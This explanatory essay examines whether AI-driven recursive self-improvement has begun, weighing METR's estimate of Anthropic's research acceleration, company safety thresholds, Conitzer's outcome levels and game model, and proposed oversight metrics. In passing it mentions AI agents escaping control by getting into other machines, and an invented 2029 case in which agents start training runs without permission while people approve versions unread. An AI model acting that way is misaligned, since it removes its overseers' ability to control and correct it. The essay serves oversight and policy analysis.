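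Epoch's public index covers all developers, and its best score has risen by about 15 points a year for some time, with no doubling in that rate. This doesn't refute METR, because the best score can rise steadily while one company speeds up. A company that went from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 16 would have doubled its own pace, but it might only be keeping up with the leaders. Epoch also can't include models that nobody outside the company has used. Still, METR's assessment covers only one company, so it doesn't show that AI progress across the field has doubled in speed.

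The AECI is also limited because it consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR says only that Anthropic has sped up on "well-specified tasks". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gives two reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration: the index may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, if automating more research tasks is already increasing the pace.

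### What the 80 per cent refers to

METR guesses that AI causes a majority, "perhaps ≈80%", of the current acceleration, but it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. The percentage is a share of the increase in pace, not the share of research that AI does. It is also unrelated to Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code.

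It is tempting to conclude that AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, but there is more than one way to do the sum. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2:

- If AI's help had been the only change, it would have added 0.8, for a pace of 1.8.
- If AI's help disappeared today, the pace would fall to 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI.
- If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI's share is 2^0.8, which is also about 1.7.

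*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7. The differences between these methods are small compared with METR's own uncertainty. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.2. If it were 3, AI alone would have more than doubled the pace by any of the three methods.

It's harder to judge whether 80 per cent is about right. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might explain how it began but not why it has lasted. This is an argument by elimination, so it is weaker if the list of alternatives leaves out a plausible cause. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning that led METR from "mostly AI" to a number.

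### Whether Anthropic disagrees

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about six weeks before METR's assessment. The card reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. This is consistent with METR's central estimate for AI's contribution, which is also below two. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which fits the 1.7 calculated above. The two estimates aren't independent, though, since both depend on Anthropic's data.

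Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. In a public risk report in August, it estimated that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

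METR is right about that. Nobody can measure research speed accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording drew attention to a difference too small to matter. But the number two has practical consequences at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the company's safety policy, which defines a threshold of "dramatic" acceleration with two conditions:

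1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published the same week, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

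Someone could accept all of METR's figures and still side with either. The first condition compares today's pace with the fastest earlier rate, but METR compares it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may have been slower. If the fastest earlier rate was 20 per cent higher than the rate in that period, a pace twice METR's baseline is only about 1.7 times Anthropic's. The second condition doesn't specify whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it. If it must account for all of it, a speedup of 1.7 or 1.8 times from AI isn't enough.

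METR also reviewed the August document. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public document understated the acceleration overall.

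### Twelve times, eight times and twice

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an older model a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't necessarily speed up the company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions.

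A twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain for the company could both be true, however. Cotra explains how a small increase in overall progress may require a very large increase in research labour:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
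2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experiments. With the same experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required amount of labour keeps rising.

Cotra allows for a range of two to three in the first step, which gives four to nine times the labour in the second. After adding something for the third, she arrives at about ten times, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower. This is close to what the staff reported. Her calculation helps explain why the polls aren't absurd, but it can't be evidence that AI has doubled the pace, because she assumes that at the start.

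People quote all of the following as the amount by which AI has sped up Anthropic:

| Figure | What has grown by this factor | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | how much staff feel they get done | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls |
| about 10 | research labour, if AI has doubled the pace | Cotra |
| 8 | lines of code per engineer per day | Anthropic |
| 2.5 to 3 | the rate at which algorithms improve, on the same assumption | Cotra |
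| 1.9 | the rate at which Anthropic's index scores rise | METR |
| 1.7 to 1.8 | the pace of progress, counting only AI's contribution | arithmetic from METR's estimates |

A headline writer who picked the first row and one who picked the last would appear to disagree by a factor of seven.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout this period, but METR found that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which helps to show that something else caused the speed-up. The finding doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic hasn't tried holding training compute, staff and other outside inputs fixed.

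A loop that can't sustain itself could also have doubled the pace. Suppose outside inputs keep growing at their old rate and the loop has a strength of 0.5, so that each bit of progress eventually leads to half as much again. The inputs bring one unit of progress, the loop adds a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s):

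| Strength of the loop | Pace eventually settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times the old pace |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | never settles |

If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a loop strength of about 0.4 would explain it. The true strength might be higher, because the pace may still be rising before it settles. So METR's finding is good evidence against a very weak loop, but it doesn't show that the loop has reached a strength of 1.

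Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the loop one step at a time. He thinks the first step, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. On the second step, from labour to total research effort, some economists hold that labour can't help much unless computing power for experiments grows too. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest version of this view. A shortage of computing power might still slow progress later, which he always considered the more plausible version.

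He has changed his mind least about the third step of the loop, from research effort to better AI. He makes a good point about sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but deny that AI supplied the extra labour. They have to believe that research effort has become more productive, for instance because of new training methods. That would make the third step stronger than expected, even if another step is weak.

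Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. He is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and says it "still could go either way."

Lifland, Kokotajlo (the lead author of *AI 2027*) and their colleagues have shifted their views further. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. They calculate that AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them expect that in 2027 a company will have AI systems good enough to replace its human researchers. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

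These are forecasts. In the full title of their post, they predict that the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027", so even they don't claim that it has begun. Their prediction also relies heavily on METR's assessment, so it isn't independent evidence for what METR found.

METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

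### What the companies count

Most other evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from companies' reports about themselves. These usually measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the work goes.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited this or the company's other figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't show that people do less. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once did. A fifth of that would be 1.6 times the old amount, so people could be writing more code by hand than before.

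Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate the effect on research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he finds in every model he tried that coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the most obvious one to question, since AI can easily write three lines where a person would write one.

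In a recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task stays the same, so the larger speed-up is evidence that the models improved. But the effect on Anthropic's research depends on how much time such code takes up. If it took up a tenth of the time in a training run, a threefold speed-up would make the whole run 7 per cent faster, and a 52-fold speed-up 11 per cent faster.

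Anthropic's most direct measure of automation is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which it put at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. If the ratings are accurate, they show that people rapidly handed tasks over to Claude. They don't show whether Claude does these tasks faster or better than the people who used to lead them, so we can't infer the pace of progress from the share of work.

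Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from Anthropic's automation figures that AI could replace the company's human researchers in late 2027. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Intern" and "researcher" are OpenAI's own labels for levels of ability, so their meaning depends on its definitions rather than on what a person in that job can do.

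### Tests outside the companies' own measures

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, described in step one, is a rare independent test of whether AI can do research by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers rejected the results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

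This doesn't contradict METR, because an assistant can double a team's pace even if it can't write an acceptable paper alone. By November, Anthropic also had better models than Opus 4.8. But the experiment is evidence against treating OpenAI's "intern" or Claude's 26 per cent as a sign that people are no longer needed.

The main evidence that AI is improving more slowly than its test scores suggest comes from step two, which compares forecasts with real tasks at OpenAI. Naam also uses data from Google, but hardly any from Anthropic, because it hasn't published the same detail.

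METR and Naam are therefore looking at different companies and different kinds of task. AI at Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks while AI at OpenAI improves slowly on messy ones. If Naam's data are typical, though, METR's doubling matters less than it seems, because it wouldn't extend to much of the work people want AI to do, including the messier parts of AI research.

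### Verdicts by definition

By November 2026, the record supported these answers to the question of whether "it" had begun:

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| RSI: AI helps to make better AI | yes, for years | even sceptics accept that companies use AI in this work |
| RSI: a system gets better at improving, not just at its tasks | probably, if the "system" is Anthropic with its staff | METR attributes most of the faster pace to AI |
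| RSI: AI has fully automated its own improvement | no | people direct the work and make the most important contributions |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | not shown | outside inputs kept growing, and a loop of strength 0.4 or 0.5 could explain the pace |
| Intelligence explosion: years of AI progress take months or less | not yet | two years of progress took one |
| Intelligence explosion: capability reaches infinity in finite time | no | every measured capability is finite, and no finite record could show that it will become infinite |

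The fifth verdict depends on an ordinary reading of the definition by Chan and colleagues. Their main calculation uses a tenfold speed-up, and a twofold one is well short of that. An overly literal reading could still count a twofold speed-up, because two years of progress would take twelve months.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month, Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. The two do not necessarily disagree, because Amodei was describing a mechanism and Naam was asking about a process that the mechanism may or may not cause. Under the first definition in the table, Amodei is right, and his claim would have been true years earlier. Under the third, which two Anthropic staff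 members use, he is wrong unless "starting" includes a stage at which people still run the research.

Press accounts also differ in what they mean by RSI. The Indian Express defines it as an AI that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention. Rodriguez describes it as a cycle in which each model does more of the work on the next, and says that Anthropic might be on the cusp of it. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away. All three are writing about METR's assessment, and they could accept every number in it and still disagree about whether RSI has arrived.

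Much of the argument over Anthropic's safety threshold is also about words. The company can settle that part by stating which earlier rate it uses for comparison and what share of a doubling AI must cause.

But Naam and METR also disagree about a fact, which clearer definitions won't settle. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means its strength is 0.1 to 0.2. By the simple formula above, such a loop could eventually make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, while METR's central estimates imply 1.7 or 1.8 times. Both could be right only if the true figures were near the bottom of METR's range, or if Anthropic's loop were much stronger than the one Naam has in mind.

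Two other factual questions are whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work and whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed. If it included monthly figures for the length of real tasks that Claude completes for Anthropic's staff, outsiders could compare those figures with the data from OpenAI and Google that Naam relies on.

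## What very fast improvement would do to the words

Suppose an AI system begins to improve fifty times as fast as before, so that it makes a year's worth of progress in about a week. The words for describing this come from slower cases, real and imagined. They assume that models come in separate generations, that improvement starts from a human level, that progress is measured in calendar time, that benchmarks still leave room for higher scores, and that there is a single system to refer to. Very fast improvement would undermine some of these assumptions more than others.

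### What the words rely on

Companies now train, name, test and release each model, so people can say that one model helped to build the next. If a system changes its weights every hour, nobody will bother to name the versions, and "the next model" will stop referring to anything. People can instead specify the date and time at which they used the system, as a student can when citing a Wikipedia page, which has no editions. The term "generation time" will still be usable, because each round of improvement will still take time.

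Very fast improvement can make it easier to say when an AI reached the human level. Suppose one expert tests programming and another tests judgement about what to research, and at the old pace the AI would have passed the second test a year after the first. If it improves so fast that it passes both within about a week of each other, the experts will hardly disagree about the date. This works only if the AI improves at both tasks. If it gets much better at programming but not at choosing what to research, one expert will say it has passed the human level and the other will say it hasn't.

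Measuring progress by the year causes more trouble, because an annual rate can't distinguish a week of extremely fast progress from a year of moderately faster progress. If progress runs at fifty times the normal pace for one week and at the normal pace for the other 51, the year contains 101 weeks' worth of progress, nearly double the usual amount. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is also about double, but there the faster pace seems to have lasted about a year.

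Once a system reaches the maximum score on a test, its results level off, just as they would if it had stopped improving. METR's time horizon measure hit a similar limit at 16 hours, and longer tasks took months to become available. Other measures stay useful for longer, such as how much computing power a system needs for a fixed job, or how often each version beats the previous one.

It may also be hard to say which system is improving. Thousands of agents could be rewriting one another's tools, and an inspector's morning list of agents would be out of date by evening. An inspector would do better to start with the chips, the accounts that can use them and the people who can approve a change, because these all turn over more slowly.

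### Thresholds with a waiting period

The calendar matters most where a company has promised to act when a word applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, and either of two signs is enough:

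- an agent that is a superhuman research scientist
- an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months"

OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI's post about a new model still linked to the 2025 version.

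The framework gives four weeks as an example of a fifth, which puts the original interval at about twenty. It doesn't say how many months "several" is. If it is only three, this much happens before the second sign can apply:

| Pace compared with 2024 | Time for an improvement like o1 to o3 | Such improvements in three months | 2024-style progress in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4 weeks | 3 | 15 months |
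| 10 times | 2 weeks | 6 | 2.5 years |
| 50 times | under 3 days | 32 | 12.5 years |

So the faster a system improves, the more it improves before OpenAI has to call it Critical on these grounds.

OpenAI's waiting period keeps a company from having to halt development just because it might happen to schedule two models to finish in the same month. Counting improvements instead of months would give the same protection. If the pace had to last for two successive improvements, the threshold would apply after eight weeks at five times the old pace and after less than six days at fifty times. The amount of progress would be the same in both cases.

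Someone still has to measure the pace, which takes time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before publishing an estimate. At fifty times the old pace, more than ten years' worth of progress would happen in those weeks. A threshold meant to apply within days therefore needs automatic measurements that the company has set up in advance.

The first sign, a superhuman research scientist, has no waiting period, so it might apply earlier. But research has many parts, and people would have to agree that an agent is superhuman at enough of them. Anthropic's threshold also avoids the delay, because in Cotra's summary it is a doubling of the pace that the company "observes or expects". The company could act on an expectation without waiting, although its staff may disagree about what to expect.

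*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's threshold is too permissive and that nobody can measure it, since the framework defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes halting instead when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, with an independent body in charge of the evaluation. This threshold is a level of ability, so it doesn't become weaker as progress speeds up. The test would be hard to build, since timing a single task could take a skilled person two months, and the tasks would have to be ready long before they were needed.

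Companies can also take a while to decide that a word applies. In July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that a recent hack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the Critical level of risk. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold and that no earlier model had received this label. The experts and OpenAI may have had different models in mind, and OpenAI ran more tests in between. Still, more than five weeks passed between the experts' claim and the company's first use of the word. If a dispute over self-improvement took that long in the fast case, five years' worth of progress would happen before it ended.

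### Whether prediction fails

Vinge thought our existing models of the world would stop working once greater-than-human intelligence arrived, which is a stronger claim than saying the words would come late. If he was right about all our models, better words wouldn't help, because nobody would have anything reliable to say.

Speed alone reduces how far ahead people can forecast, whether or not the AI is more intelligent than they are. Forecasts that hold up for two years of ordinary progress would hold up for only about two weeks if progress were fifty times faster. Intelligence adds a separate problem, because to know exactly what a more intelligent being will think of, we would have to think of it ourselves. Someone watching a chess program play an opponent rated 1,200 points lower can't predict the program's moves, because if she could, she could play as well as it does. But she can predict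 that it will win, and be right about 999 times in 1,000.

So some predictions survive and others don't:

| Statement about the AI | Does it survive? | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do more calculations than its chips allow | yes | nothing, but it may get more chips |
| Its signals take at least a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth | yes | nothing known |
| Each new version takes at least a week to train | for a while | a method that doesn't need a long training run |
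| One company holds the computers it runs on | at first | a sale, a theft, or an AI that gets into other people's machines |
| It will make a particular discovery next | no | |

The safest statements are the least useful. The speed of light still allows fifteen messages a second to the far side of the world, so a government can't use that limit to judge whether it has time to act. A minimum training time and the location of the chips are more useful for that, and inspectors can check both, though they would have to keep checking because either could change. They would also need to distinguish who owns the computers from who decides what runs on them, since a company can lose control of its agents while still owning the computers they run on.

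Vinge's claim is therefore too broad, but it holds for what an AI will discover and how. Ord suggests treating a singularity in an equation as a sign of where something the equation leaves out must take over, and a forecast can come with a similar limit. Someone can test the claim that a forecast is good until training takes less than a week, but it doesn't follow that nobody can know anything after that, and nobody can test that further claim.

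### Three kinds of outcome

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of RSI. He bases this partly on an event that FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, held in October 2026. He joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One member said he couldn't imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security holes in computer systems to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was to make sure that the AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

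The group soon found that its members meant different things by RSI, but Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much mainly because people imagined different results. Apart from the possibility that RSI fizzles out, he describes three levels:

1. The AI is a much stronger version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but it affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
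2. The AI acts in the physical world by itself, for instance by running factories that make robots, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. The AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp. They see the world change without understanding what is happening.

At the third level, Conitzer says, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, so we can understand anything given enough time. Conitzer isn't sure. He imagines aliens who can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but have so little feeling for the subject that they could never invent the wheel.

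This third level is close to what Vinge had in mind, and he may turn out to be right. Even then, people could report how much electricity the AI used, how many factories it had built and how quickly both were growing, but they could no longer explain its reasons. Conitzer knows of hardly anyone who has worked out which level a successful RSI process would reach. He notes that Favaro and Clark seem to expect something milder, because they write in their essay for Anthropic that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

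Well before AI thinks in alien concepts, it may produce too much work for people to describe. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight while experts could still understand any single piece of it. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A company in this position might be unable to say what its AI had changed last week, even though each change would make sense to anyone who read it.

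### The choice to start

Conitzer also examines the common claim that companies or countries are in a prisoner's dilemma over RSI, in which each does better by starting it but all would be better off if nobody did. He imagines two players. Starting RSI brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two RSI processes adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. When both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, compared with 0 if neither does. His payoffs give three cases:

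| Damage r | What each player should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | start | both gain |
| between 1/2 and 1 | start | both lose, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| above 1 | not start | neither gains nor loses |

Two attempts at RSI may be no more dangerous than one, if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does and nobody knows which. In that case, once one player starts, the other faces the same risk whether or not it starts too, so it may as well take the benefit. With r at 3/2, each player does better to start if the other starts, and to hold back if the other holds back. Both players starting is therefore stable, although it leaves each with −1/2, when each would have 0 if both held back.

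Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither gains by giving up candles unless the other does too. He thinks they could have got into this position gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years and carrying on out of habit when the shops had only large ones left. If AI companies are in the same position, an agreement between them would be more useful than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that trusted the other to keep the agreement would have no reason to break it.

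The model is very simple, with equal damage to both sides and no option to go ahead halfway. It is most useful for showing how much depends on r, which the phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't specify. Someone who expects the first of Conitzer's levels might put r at 1/4 and want to go ahead, while someone who expects the third might put it far above 1. They could agree that a company was about to start RSI and still be thinking of different games.

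The model also assumes a moment when each player either presses a button or doesn't. Conitzer concedes there may be no such moment, but says people could create one by clearly defining a red line. Without a red line, a company could move from AI that helps its researchers to AI that replaces them without ever having to decide whether to press the button.

### The case for keeping the old words

A rough term can be good enough to act on. A guard at a uranium store needs to know that too much uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, but not how many neutrons each split atom releases. "Intelligence explosion" might serve in the same way as a warning that a process may reinforce itself and become hard to stop.

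The danger also doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can understand, monitor and interrupt them. They admit that neither side has an agreed scale, so the gap is shorthand and can't be calculated. The gap may already be unsafe without growing, or it may grow and still leave enough of a margin. An AI that improves in a straight line will eventually exceed what its supervisors can handle if they don't improve at all, so someone who warns of an explosion may be right about the danger even if the growth isn't explosive.

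This is a good defence of the words as warnings. But "chain reaction" helps the guard because everyone agrees that the right response is to keep the material apart. People who hear "intelligence explosion" might want to halt development, speed up safety research or buy shares. And the engineers who run a reactor need the numbers, as does a company that must soon decide whether to stop a training run.

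### The view that the concept is idle

Other critics would drop the concept because nothing has ever matched it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi counted "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He says that self-improvement experiments make modest gains over a cycle or two and then level off, that people invented every major new design of recent years, and that performance has followed smooth trends. He adds that Good's word "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious research, replaced by terms such as "frontier AI".

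He also argues that an explosion should make each improvement cheaper, but that the opposite has happened. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. The spending is a fair point, but the exam results are much weaker evidence. The best models were by then close to full marks, so an explosion would have produced the same slowdown on that exam.

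Part of El Louadi's case, that AI does nothing to speed up its own development, is also harder to maintain now. METR's assessment a year later found that one company had roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI. His main claim still stands. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today".

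A concept can be useful before anything matches it, but only if someone can say what would count as an instance. A town can build a wall against a flood higher than any in its records if its engineers can estimate how high the water might rise. Some uses of "singularity" don't meet this condition, but a claim that AI progress will run at ten times its 2024 pace with no extra chips or staff does.

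### What could replace the words

One replacement is a single number. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed limits at the end of November 2026 on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and favours setting them by perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

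Perplexity is quick to calculate, which would be a great advantage if AI were improving very fast. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A loop that improved only a model's reasoning or its tools could run for weeks without changing the model's perplexity. OpenAI also calculates its published values on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

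Another approach is to count AI's share of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Agents therefore supplied about three quarters of the working days. This measures effort, so an agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, doubt that any single metric is enough and propose fourteen. Some track how much of AI research is automated, some track the pace of progress, and the rest track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They intend the metrics to be read together. For example, if AI has more say in important decisions and its work also contains more defects, that is more worrying than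 either change alone.

The table gives six of the fourteen, with a judgement of how each would fare in the fast case:

| Metric | What it records | At fifty times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | works if the company calculates it every few days |
| Staff surveys | how much researchers use AI and how much they think it helps | out of date before anyone has read the answers |
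| Headcount | number and seniority of researchers | changes too slowly, because hiring and dismissal take months |
| Use of computing power | how much goes to each research activity | available at once from the company's own systems |
| Defects | share of AI's work that turns out to be faulty, by level of review | late, because someone has to find the faults first |
| Permission lists | which actions AI may take, and with how much human approval | works at any pace if the company enforces the list |

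If AI improved very fast, permission lists would remain the most useful measure, because they record what AI is allowed to do next. Nearly all other measures record what it has already done.

None of the fourteen comes with a level at which a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues make this complaint, and add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed such levels for the similar figures they publish. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and have the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Those people wouldn't need to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can, but they would need to know how the work was designed and what the code does. If they failed, that piece of work would stop until they could pass.

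This test doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence, and it gets harder to pass as work speeds up. If auditors checked every change, no loop could run faster than people could learn what it had done. In practice they would check only a sample, so a fast system could do a great deal between two audits. Bodkin and colleagues also mention a proposal for a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. With a three-month delay, a loop that depends on new models could complete at most four rounds a year. A government could enforce the delay without deciding whether an explosion was under way.

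### A form for describing a case

Describing rapid self-improvement requires seven entries. This invented example covers 3 to 24 March 2029 at a company whose AI has begun to improve very quickly.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Loop | Agents rewrite the code that gives an existing model extra training, use it to train a new version, and hand the work over to that version. The number of chips stays the same. |
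| AI's share of the work | Agents chose and ran all the experiments. Four people approved each version after about 20 minutes, without reading the code. |
| Measure | The computing power needed to pass a fixed set of 300 research-programming tasks fell to a sixteenth of its starting level. |
| Pace against an earlier period | The four halvings took 8, 6, 4 and 3 days. In 2028, each halving took 21 weeks. The average pace was therefore 28 times that of 2028. |
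| Generation time | There were 12 versions. The first took 72 hours and the last took 24. Safety tests take up 16 of those hours and haven't become any shorter. |
| Breadth | Programming and mathematics improved a great deal. The score on office work went from 61 to 62 out of 100. Nobody tested the AI's judgement about what to research. |
| Who controls it | The company owns the chips, and three managers can stop the work. Agents can start training runs without permission but can't rent more chips. No outsider has checked any of this. |

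Only some of the old labels fit this case. It is a self-sustaining acceleration over the three weeks, because the halvings got faster while the staff and chips stayed the same. It is arguably an intelligence explosion as Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term, since 84 weeks' worth of efficiency progress took three weeks, but it isn't one in the strict sense. The pace is well above OpenAI's fivefold threshold, but it hasn't lasted several months.

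An official can learn more from the entries. If the company keeps its safety tests as they are, new versions can't arrive more than once every 16 hours, so she should find out whether anyone plans to shorten the tests. The AI has hardly improved at office work, so a sudden loss of office jobs is not her first worry. If halvings keep taking three days, each further week will bring as much progress as 49 weeks at the 2028 pace, so she should call one of the three managers before she convenes a committee.
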